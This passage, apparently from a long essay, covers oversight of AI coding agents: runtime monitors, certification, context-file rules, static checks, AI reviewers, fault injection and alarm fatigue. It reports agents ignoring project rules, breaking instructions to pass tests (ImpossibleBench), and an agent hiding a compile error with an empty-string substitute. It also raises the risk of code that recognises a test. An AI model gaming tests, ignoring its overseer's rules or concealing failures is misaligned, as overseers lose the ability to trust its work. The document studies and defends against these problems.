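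This version also has a weakness. Once the train slows to below 10 metres per second, holding its speed for one more second is safe again, so the module hands control back to the faulty program. A second later, the module has to brake again. The train never hits the obstacle but creeps towards it in jerks. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the baseline controller in charge until a set condition is met, such as a person having examined the problem. That suits an overseer well if the machine can wait in a safe state, because handing control back automatically could hide a recurring bug, much like a supervisor that restarts the same process thousands of times a day.

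### One takeover in the air

An aircraft cannot brake to a standstill, so its backup system needs another safe state to put it in. Fixed-wing aircraft can circle safely, and spacecraft can hold a safe orbit. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter only steers the aircraft away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

Hobbs and colleagues describe one such takeover over Arizona in May 2016, in which the untrusted controller was a human being.

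1. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds.
2. His instructor, flying nearby, ordered him by radio to recover, first at 12,500 feet and then twice more. A cockpit voice also warned him about his altitude.
3. Auto GCAS meanwhile kept predicting the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began, and comparing it with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin.
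4. At about the time of the third radio call, it detected an imminent collision and took control. It rolled the wings level and pulled up.
5. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The warnings in step 2 were prompt and accurate, but the pilot could not hear them. If the design had relied on alerting him, the aircraft would have crashed and killed him.

The system is also required to notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and to record data about each one. It should release control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. When a machine has no safe state, fail-loud design needs to keep the vital function going and still report the failure, as this system does.

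Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since with faulty navigation data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started recovering when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still avoid a crash. One pilot thought a single needless recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off.

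### Where a monitor can fail

The arrangement protects the machine only if the decision module and the baseline controller keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system could crash either one. If agent-written code shares a processor with its monitor, it might also use up the memory or processor time that the monitor needs. As a remedy, *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that puts the safety controller and decision module on a separate chip.

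They also need trustworthy measurements. A simpler backup controller would not have saved Ariane 5 if it had taken its orientation from the same two units. Their predictions also depend on a model of the machine, which may not match real conditions. A train on wet rails, for example, may need more than 800 metres to stop. A wider margin helps, but it also causes more needless takeovers.

In many machines, the baseline controller is hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that it does not need to be verified if the system checks its plans while running. Before the machine obeys a new command, the baseline controller must propose a complete plan for reaching safety from the resulting position. If the plan passes the check, the machine obeys the command and stores the plan; otherwise, it follows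 the last plan that passed. The researchers proved that this design is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Would it suit agent-written code?

In some ways Simplex suits agents better than human programmers. Agents can rewrite the advanced controller many times a day, and engineers need not verify the monitor again each time, because it does not depend on how that controller works. The overseer can concentrate on a few dozen lines of code, such as the train's decision module. With the black-box version, an agent could also write the baseline controller, as long as somebody else verifies the check.

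But a monitor enforces only the limits someone has written down. An infusion pump's monitor could cap the hourly dose of a drug, but a wrong dose below the cap would still pass, just as an exchange rate of 1.01 passes the invoice job's plausibility check. Many of the things people want from software are harder to state than physical limits such as braking distance. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

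The limits should not come from the agent alone. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on combining language models with runtime monitors, warns that engineers cannot accept model-written properties "at face value". An agent that misunderstands the braking distance may build the same mistake into both the controller and its monitor.

### Certifying code that an AI wrote

In September 2026 EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety regulator, set out a rule for companies that use AI tools, presumably including coding agents. If a company fully and independently verifies what a tool produces, the tool itself may need no approval. If the company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification, a formal demonstration that people can trust it for that purpose.

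Qualifying an agent looks difficult for now. At a June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, an engineer from the software company Wind River noted that qualified tools are expected to be predictable, whereas AI results are probabilistic. Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, concluded that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. EASA warns that placing a human in the loop is not enough, and that the person also needs a workable role. A reviewer does not have a workable role when approving thousands of lines of code without time to read them.

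ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists two upcoming standards: ISO 22440, a draft with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard planned for the end of 2026.

The remaining option is to verify the code. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, argue that AI-written code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. In their system, a language model drafts Java code, and established engineering tools check it using formal models that the developer never has to read. They call the resulting evidence a step toward certification, which seems fair because the standards require much more than a proof about the code.

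In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had language models write C++ for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They refined the code with automatic checks, tests and simulation, and concluded that their method ensures compliance with safety-critical requirements. One driving function is weak evidence for such a general claim, and cruise control is a fairly forgiving choice because an attentive driver can take over when it fails.

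Compliance with coding rules is another part of the evidence. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checks AI-written code against MISRA C++, a set of rules for writing safer C++, because DO-178C requires developers to define and follow coding standards. A program can follow all of these rules and still implement the wrong requirement.

A runtime monitor could reduce the verification work that EASA's first option requires. The company would still have to verify the agent's code to some degree, but it could reserve the strictest checks for the monitor, which is much smaller. Aviation has begun to accept this division of work, and an ASTM standard already covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. *Watchdogs and Oracles* suggests that monitors' records could also serve as evidence for certification, by showing engineers and auditors why the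 monitor rejected a command.

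## How can agents be made to write code that fails loudly?

An overseer can ask an agent for code that fails loudly, reject code that breaks a rule, structure the program so that failures are hard to ignore, or cause failures on purpose and see what the program does. The later methods in this list generally depend less on the agent's cooperation but take more work to set up.

### Instructions

OpenAI's *Model guidance* includes a default prompt for Codex models that forbids "success-shaped fallbacks" and "broad catches or silent defaults." It tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. A handler that catches every error and sets the rate to 1.0 violates all of these instructions.

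Other parts of the prompt work against failing loudly by telling the model to deliver working code and to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing. A model without an exchange rate might consider 1.0 a reasonable assumption. But the prompt also lets the model finish with "an explicit blocker plus a targeted question", so it can stop without guessing.

A project can add its own rules in a context file, a plain text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Codex's harness collects these files from the user's settings and the project's folders and inserts them into the conversation before the user's request. Files in deeper folders take precedence, so the folder with the invoice job can have stricter rules than the rest of the project. The model receives the rules as text and can fail to follow them.

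Agents ignore many such rules. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared instructions in real context files with the changes agents then made to the same projects. They used an AI model to write a small checking script for each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions on at least one relevant change. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

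These figures are rough. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% checked the right thing. Half of the instructions also had three relevant changes or fewer. The split between "always" and "never" seems real, though, since it held for 86.2% of the instructions with at least five relevant changes. If so, an agent that has ignored a rule several times will probably go on ignoring it, and an overseer can learn a lot from its first few changes. The study has no separate figure for rules about error handling.

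*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) is more favourable and found that agents follow context files well, for example by running more tests and using a project's own tools more when a file was present. Instructions to run tests or use particular tools may be easier to follow than a rule about error handling, which applies to every function the agent writes.

The wording of a rule can matter a great deal. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the context files for 86 programming tasks. The rule required the comment `# @tracked` in every Python function the agent added or changed. The table shows how often agents marked every such function.

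| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

"Never swallow an exception" resembles the wording that Sonnet 5 followed least. But the researchers tested only one sentence of each type, and their prohibition was a double negative ("never" and "without"), so a plain ban might do better. Still, it takes no extra effort to phrase the rule as a direct instruction, such as "Send an alert and stop the job on every failure to get a rate."

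Naming the property the code should have in the prompt also helps. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) had ten models write code for 24 everyday tasks, such as refunding an order. They crashed each program just before each of its database, file and email operations, then ran it again. When four of the models, mostly larger general-purpose ones and including Claude Sonnet 5, got a plain request, a crash could leave the data in an unsafe state, such as half-updated, in 26% of their working programs. The share fell to 6% when the prompt asked for data that stays consistent after a crash and code that is safe to run again. For the other six, which were coding models run on the researchers' own hardware, it fell only from 50% to 37%.

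Telling the models that "this code will run in production" had much less effect. It lowered the unsafe share by 9 points for the general-purpose models and did not change it for the others.

In another version, the prompt contained no request for safety but stated that the database would save each change immediately. With that prompt, the unsafe share of the general-purpose models' database code fell from 54% to 25%, while the other models' share barely changed (78% to 74%). This supports telling a capable agent which errors to expect. However, the study measured whether data survives a crash, not whether the programs reported their failures.

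An ignored instruction can itself be a silent failure. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a context file gives no confirmation that the agent has followed it, so a breach may go unnoticed unless another tool checks for it.

### Automatic rules

A static check examines code without running it. Python can turn a program into a tree of its parts, and a short script can search this tree for handlers that catch everything and never raise an exception themselves:

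```python
import ast

def suspicious_handlers(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ExceptHandler):
            broad = node.type is None or ast.unparse(node.type) == "Exception"
            raises = any(isinstance(n, ast.Raise) for n in ast.walk(node))
            if broad and not raises:
                yield node.lineno        # the line to reject
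```

If the project refuses any change that this script flags, the agent can't submit the handler that sets the rate to 1.0. But the agent could catch only `ConnectionError` and still set the rate to 1.0, and the script wouldn't flag it. The project would also refuse a harmless handler that catches every exception, alerts the overseer and uses yesterday's rate. A static check examines how the code is written, which isn't a reliable sign of whether the code hides failures.

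*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that automatically turns a project's context file into such checks. A language model reads each instruction and writes a small program to enforce it. Some of these programs inspect the code, and others intercept the agent's commands. If the file forbids a command, for example, the program blocks it and returns an error that quotes the rule.

Sharma tested the tool on 300 bug-fixing tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. Agents that had only the text of the context file finished with no violations in 67.0% of the tasks. Agents that received feedback from the checks, with up to five rounds to respond, did so in 88.3%. They also fixed slightly more of the bugs (57.3% against 53.0%).

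The comparison favours the tool, because Sharma counted violations with the same checks that had given the agents feedback. The checks also make mistakes. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they found that about 83% were genuine. All the violations that remained at the end concerned how the code was written, and a rule about swallowed exceptions would be of the same kind. To enforce such a rule fully, a project has to reject any change that still breaks it.

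### Two rules that seem to conflict

Cloudflare introduced a rule that looks like the opposite of OpenAI's. Its November 2025 outage began with a program that crashed on an error, and Cloudflare now forbids the construct responsible, `.unwrap()`, in nearly all its Rust code outside tests. In Rust, a function that can fail returns either a value or an error, and the calling code has to choose what to do with it:

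```rust
let features = parse(file).unwrap();              // crash on an error
let features = parse(file)?;                      // pass the error to the caller
let features = parse(file).unwrap_or_default();   // use an empty value instead
```

OpenAI's rule forbids the third line, which hides the error, and Cloudflare's forbids the first, which crashes on it. Both allow the second, which passes the error to another part of the program that can respond to it, for example by keeping the old file and alerting an engineer. The rules work better together, because an agent given only Cloudflare's rule could write the third line, and the program might then carry on with meaningless bot scores, much as the old proxy did. Given only OpenAI's rule, an agent could write the first line and take down the whole service over one bad file.

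Passing an error along only helps if some code eventually deals with it. No code in the four-line invoice job does, so the job stops. Stopping is fine for a nightly job but not for a program that serves millions of websites, so Cloudflare needs the stricter rule.

### AI reviewers

Cloudflare enforces its rules with AI reviewers, which examine every change and flag possible breaches for additional human review. It says these rules would have stopped the code behind both of its 2025 outages before release. That is plausible for `.unwrap()`, but an ordinary static check could find it just as well. An AI reviewer is more useful for rules that need judgement, such as Cloudflare's requirement that a service check the state of the systems it depends on before it processes anything. Cloudflare has not said how many breaches its reviewers miss.

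A small test suggests that an AI reviewer can miss many problems. Parris gave the model MiniMax-M2 three files that had failed a total of 22 checks by his fixed scanner, AIRA. The model passed 17 of the 22, including every failed check in two of the files. In a larger run, it found nothing wrong in a collection of 1,124 files where the scanner had reported 3,297 problems, but that result means little because part of the collection didn't fit in the prompt and was cut off.

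The three files fit in the prompt, so the cut-off does not explain the result for them. Parris sees the result as a sign that AI models overlook hidden failures when they review code as well as when they write it. But three files from one company and a single model are very little evidence. Parris also treats the scanner as correct, though the model may have been right to pass some of what the scanner flagged. To test his interpretation, people would have to judge the disputed findings without knowing which reviewer reported them.

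Two other studies give reason for caution about using language models to review agents' code. In Sharma's experiment, a second group of agents got feedback from an AI critic, Claude Opus 4.5, instead of from fixed checks. Only 50.3% of their final changes were free of violations, a lower share than with no feedback. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model to judge whether proposed changes came with evidence of proper testing. The model agreed with human labels in 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of evidence, although the two human raters also often disagreed with each other. Dautovi and Wu concluded that the model's verdicts partly reflected how a change was presented. This is a problem when reviewing agents' work because agents tend to write tidy descriptions of it.

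An overseer should therefore use fixed checks wherever a rule is precise enough for them, and an AI reviewer for the rest. A person can dismiss the reviewer's false alarms, as happens at Cloudflare, but will not see the problems it misses.

### Types and checks at the boundaries

Instead of searching finished code for hidden failures, an overseer can set up the program so that they are harder to write. One way is to make failure part of a function's type, the description of what it can return:

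```python
@dataclass
class Rate:
    value: float

@dataclass
class NoRate:
    reason: str

def fetch_rate() -> Rate | NoRate:
    ...

result = fetch_rate()
invoice.dollars = invoice.euros * result.value   # the type checker objects
```

A type checker looks for such mismatches before the program runs. It rejects the last line because `result` may be a `NoRate`, which has no value to multiply by. The agent has to write code that handles the missing rate before the program can pass the check.

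An agent can still write bad code in a language with strict types. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example from a Mac application written in Swift, which can contact a server with or without a login token. The agent had written a function that always required a token, so the compiler rejected a call that might not have one. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent made the call pass an empty string whenever the token was missing. This removed the error, but the function could no longer distinguish a missing token from a real one. The proper fix was to add a question mark, which marks the token as optional.

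This is one anecdote, and the agent used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. But an agent could take a similar shortcut in the invoice job by satisfying the type checker with `1.0 if isinstance(result, NoRate) else result.value`. The type still helps, because the substitution appears on a specific line where a reviewer can see it.

A check at the boundary of the program, where its results leave, does not depend on how the agent wrote the rest. The overseer could supply the function that saves the invoices and put it in a file that the agent cannot edit:

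```python
def save(invoices):
    for invoice in invoices:
        used = invoice.dollars / invoice.euros
        if abs(used / yesterdays_rate() - 1) > 0.05:
            raise ValueError(f"Invoice {invoice.number} uses a rate of {used}")
    write_file(invoices)
```

This function calculates the rate from the amounts themselves. If yesterday's rate was 1.10, an invented rate of 1.0 differs from it by 9%, so the function raises an exception before it writes anything. It would also reject a rate of 1.01, which the wider limits of 0.5 and 2.0 let through. If the currency really moves by more than 5% in a day, the job stops needlessly and someone has to approve the rate.

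*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) type-checks code that an agent writes and immediately runs as part of its own work. The surrounding program specifies what type of result it needs, and a compiler checks all the code before any of it runs. In one example, an agent has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code would subtract correctly but return a sentence. In many systems, the balance would already be 50 when the mistake was found. LACUNA rejects the code before it runs, so the balance is still 100 when the agent tries again. If the agent runs out of attempts, LACUNA fails loudly by giving the program an exception with the compiler's message.

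LACUNA rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote on an information-search test. On another test, with tasks in four areas, agents did about as well with LACUNA as without it. The check guarantees only that a result has the right form, so it would accept an exchange rate of 1.0 even if that rate were wrong.

### Supervised processes

The overseer can also run the agent's code under a supervisor, as Erlang programs do. A supervisor can act only on failures that reach it, and the code must survive a restart.

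Model-written code is often unsafe to restart after a crash. When Mahmud and colleagues reran programs after a crash, 18% of the working programs from general-purpose models repeated something they had already done, such as sending an email. For the other models, the figure was 33%. The prompts for the email tasks said that the email service would ignore a repeated message if the program gave it a fixed identifier, but many programs did not use one. If a supervisor automatically restarted such a program, it would send duplicate emails.

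When the prompt required the program to be safe to run again, the stronger models' rate of repeated work fell from 18% to 0.3%, while the other models' rate fell only to 29%. An overseer who plans to use a supervisor should therefore say so in the instructions, and then test whether the program can be restarted safely.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a program responds. It is the strongest of these methods because it tests what the program does, regardless of how the agent wrote it.

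The case for testing error-handling code is older than coding agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five large data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. These systems were designed to keep working when individual parts failed, yet most of the catastrophic failures happened because the software detected an error and then handled it badly. The paper concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code could have prevented most of these catastrophic failures. Someone can run such a test without a deep understanding of the system, by triggering the error and checking the result.

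Agents seldom write tests that check whether their code fails loudly unless prompted. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, only 49.6% of the agents' pull requests that changed a program's code also changed its tests. Of the Python lines that agents added to raise an exception, 82% were not run by any test, even counting the projects' own tests.

For the invoice job, the overseer can write the most important test in a few lines. It starts the whole job with an address where no bank server answers:

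```python
import subprocess

def test_bank_is_down(tmp_path):
    output = tmp_path / "invoices.csv"
    alerts = tmp_path / "alerts.txt"
    job = subprocess.run(
        ["python", "invoice_job.py",
         "--bank", "http://localhost:1",      # nothing answers here
         "--output", str(output),
         "--alerts", str(alerts)],
        capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=60)

    assert "rate" in alerts.read_text()       # the overseer learns the cause
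    assert job.returncode != 0                # the scheduler sees a failure
    assert "ok" not in job.stdout.split()     # no false report of success
    assert not output.exists()                # no invoices go out
```

The version with a rate of 1.0 fails every part of this test. It sends no alert, finishes normally, prints "ok" and writes a file.

The plain four-line version fails too, which is less obvious. It stops with an error and writes no invoices, but it does not alert anyone. If the company's scheduler sends an alert whenever a job fails, that is good enough, and the test should include the scheduler. Otherwise the agent has to add the alert and then let the exception continue:

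```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate()
except ConnectionError as error:
    alert(f"No exchange rate from the bank: {error}")
    raise
```

The version that uses yesterday's rate and sends an alert also fails the test, because it writes a file. An overseer who accepts yesterday's rate needs a different test, perhaps one that requires an alert and checks that every invoice shows the date of its rate. To write the test, the overseer has to decide whether yesterday's rate is acceptable, whereas a request for a "robust" job leaves that decision to the agent.

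A few more tests cover the other likely faults:

| What the test does | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The bank's server accepts the connection but never answers | An alert within a minute, and no file |
| The server sends 110 instead of 1.10 | An alert that quotes the rate, and no file |
| One invoice is garbled | An alert that names the invoice, and a file with all the others |
| The job crashes while saving, and then runs again | One complete file, with each invoice in it once |
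| Nothing goes wrong | A correct file, and no alert |

The last test is essential, because a job that always sends an alert and stops would pass some of the others.

The agent should not be able to edit these tests, since agents in ImpossibleBench often broke their instructions in order to pass. For the same reason, the harness should run the tests itself and not rely on the agent's report. It also helps to vary details, such as the address of the missing server, so that the agent can't write code that recognises the test.

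### When the test environment hides the fault

A program can pass a fault-injection test because of the environment the test runs in. In an experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, for example, one model wrote a refund program that first adds $50 to the customer's credit and then marks the order as refunded. The researchers crashed the program between the two steps and ran it again.

The program passed in the default mode of Python's SQLite database library. The library had silently grouped the two steps into a transaction, so the crash cancelled the credit and the second run refunded the customer once. In autocommit, the other common mode, the database saves each step immediately. The credit survived the crash, but the order had not been marked as refunded, so the second run added another $50.

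Of the database programs that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode. Some of them contained the line `with conn:`, which could easily fool a reviewer because it looks as if it starts a transaction but does not in autocommit mode. Mahmud and colleagues recommend running the same test under a second, less forgiving configuration.

The invoice job could have a similar problem. If the test machine's scheduler sends an alert after every crash but the production scheduler doesn't, a job that sends no alerts of its own will pass the test and then fail silently in production.

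### Sending failures back to the agent

Agents can also use a failed test to repair code. Mahmud and colleagues gave all ten models 265 unsafe programs to repair, and told them the requirement and that testing had found a problem. The general-purpose models repaired 85% to 96% of the programs at the first attempt, and the other models 3% to 48%. When a crash had caused the failure, adding its details raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points on average. The stronger models could evidently write safe code but often did not do so until someone asked or a test failed.

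The typical repair changed between 37% and 77% of the program's lines, depending on the model. Some repairs also introduced a new kind of failure: 0% to 7% of the general-purpose models' repairs and 13% to 34% of the other models'. The harness therefore has to rerun every test after each repair, including those the program had already passed.

Fault injection tests only the faults somebody thinks of. An agent can suggest many of them, such as a full disk or a slow server, because most programs share them. But only someone who knows the business can add that the bank publishes no rate on public holidays, or that the payments program treats an empty file as a day without invoices.

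## Can the alarms be trusted, and can people keep up with them?

A loud failure helps only if somebody has time to deal with it. One invoice job that sends an alert every few weeks is no burden, but agents make it easy to run thousands of such programs. If 2,000 agent-written services each raise one alarm every 20 days, together they produce 100 alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, those alarms take 25 hours of work a day, so covering all seven days of the week requires more than four people on 40-hour weeks. The load grows with the number of services, which agents can probably increase much faster than a company can hire people.

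### How many of the alarms are real?

An alarm every 20 days doesn't have to mean a fault every 20 days. Suppose each service runs once a night, and its check wrongly raises an alarm on 5% of the nights when nothing is wrong. That alone produces about one alarm every 20 days. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

P(fault, given alarm) = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the chance that a service has a fault on a given night, *q* is the chance that the check reports the fault, and *f* is the chance of an alarm on a night without a fault. Suppose 5 of the 2,000 services have a fault each night and the checks report 4 of them, so *p* is 0.0025 and *q* is 0.8.

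| False-alarm rate (*f*) | False alarms a night | Real alarms a night | Share that are real | Work at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4 | 4% | 26 hours |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 29% | 3.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 | 67% | 1.5 hours |

Perfect detection would add only one real alarm a night, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would save more than 22 hours of work.

A check that rarely raises false alarms often misses more faults. The function that saves the invoices rejects any rate more than 5% away from yesterday's. A limit of 15% would end nearly all false alarms about currency moves, but it would also accept an invented rate of 1.0, which is only 9% away from 1.10. Comparing the rate with a second bank's largely avoids this trade-off, because the two banks' rates move together.

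### What people do with too many alarms

The best measurements come from hospitals, where monitors sound an alarm if a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or breathing goes outside set limits. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm on 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Specialists examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth could set off a false alarm.

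Many of the true alarms were useless too. Of 168 correct warnings of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% concerned episodes too short to need treatment. Software has the same problem when a service reports every connection that fails once and works on the next attempt, because these reports are accurate but require no action from the overseer.

Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death that brought public attention to alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms dull people's response to them. A patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

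*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132. When alarms became more frequent, responses to low-severity alarms slowed much more. Fewer than five extra alarms an hour delayed those responses by one second, while the same delay for high-severity alarms took an extra 128 an hour. Confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button, so these times do not show whether anyone dealt with the cause. Still, they suggest that grading alarms by severity helps staff keep responding quickly to the important ones.

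*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* used a stricter measure, counting a response as effective only if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and then acted on the cause or told a doctor. By this standard, 58% of responses in intensive care were ineffective, because nurses silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm or responded late. A manual on managing alarms raised the effective share only from 39% to 47%. Some of the ineffective responses probably did no harm, since silencing a false alarm is often reasonable, but silencing alarms can become a dangerous habit. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse describes a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm.

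An alarm that the overseer ignores is no more useful than one that never sounds. If a check reports 95% of faults but the overseer properly deals with only 42% of its reports, the effective *q* is about 0.4. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault each month. After a month in which the overseer notices nothing, the chance that a fault has occurred is then 13%, compared with about 1% if the overseer properly dealt with every report. The 42% is only an illustration, because software engineers may be more or less careful than nurses.

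### Messages that operators learned to dismiss

The Therac-25 radiation machine stopped and displayed a message when it detected a problem. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. For many of these stops, the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them because most did not involve patient safety.

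In March 1986, in Tyler, Texas, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave a man a massive overdose, then stopped and displayed the error "Malfunction 54". The display wrongly showed that he had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine gave him a second overdose. He died five months later. A technician from the manufacturer explained after the accident that the code meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

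The machine's alarm came promptly, but it was so common and cryptic that it did not protect the patient. A warning that the dose might be dangerously high, with no quick way to continue, would have made the second overdose much less likely.

Error messages can also lose useful details before they reach the overseer. In Wu's personal assistant, an evening summary failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was that other jobs had used up the free daily allowance of a backup AI provider. The provider's reply contained this explanation, but three programs in turn shortened the error, and the alert that reached Wu contained nothing to act on. Each program should have kept the original message and added its own.

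Several measures make alarms rarer without hiding faults. If its restart limits are sensible, a supervisor can restart a program after an occasional crash and report only repeated crashes. The monitoring system can also group alarms by cause. If 300 of the 2,000 services use the same bank server and that server goes down, the services raise 300 alarms, which would take 75 hours to examine one by one. A single alarm that names the server and lists the 300 services would take perhaps 15 minutes.

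### How closely do people check agents' code?

An overseer could reduce the number of real alarms by having people review more code before it goes into use. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the 2025 AIDev collection and found no recorded review of any kind for 61.4%. AI tools alone reviewed many of the others, so about 84% had no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* incorrectly gives 61.4% as the share without human review.

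This does not show that people neglect agents' code in particular, because in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, about 70% of each group had no recorded human review. The kind of attention did differ, as 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human pull requests. People may also read code without leaving a record, especially if they asked an agent to write it.

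More recent data suggest that review has increased. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests (those accepted into the project) without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. But for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as independent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which looks a lot like alarm fatigue.

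Agents' code also takes more effort to review when people do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

AI reviewers can take over some of this work, but they also produce false alarms. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and developers had closed without merging. For 12 of the 13 tools, less than 60% of the feedback was useful on average. Rejected pull requests may have received unusually poor reviews, so the tools could do better on other pull requests.

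Some faults get through whatever the reviewers do. *Who Finishes the Job?* followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025 and found that 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. Over a shared period, the rates were 3.7% for agents' pull requests and 2.3% for people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the uncertainty is wide (1.10 to 2.39). These figures cover only faults that somebody noticed and fixed within a month, so an invoice job that silently used a rate of 1.0 would probably have counted as a success.

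### Amazon's outages

Amazon's experience shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI tools caused a failure. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing note about the outages. Orosz (2026) reports in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* that the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent trend of incidents. It also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

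Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

Press reports based on internal documents describe a broader response. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports temporary restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* quotes the stated aim of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. In October 2026 Amazon also revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*,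 stresses that the outcome of engineers' work matters more than the tools they use.

The public evidence is not enough to determine how much AI contributed to the outages. Concentrating on 335 systems is sensible either way, because senior engineers have limited time. If they had to approve every AI-assisted change in the company, they would soon have more requests than they could keep up with, like nurses with 187 alarms a bed.

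### When the alarm itself fails

The heart monitors that Drew and colleagues studied sound a continuous foghorn tone when a poor signal stops them from checking the patient's heart rhythm. Many software checks have no such warning, so a check that has stopped running looks the same as one that is finding no problems.

The 67 checks in Wu's assistant that ran empty code because of a mismatched field name made up 8% of its 827. In simplified Python, the program that ran the checks may have worked like this:

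```python
for check in checks:
    program = check.get("code", "")   # an empty program if "code" is missing
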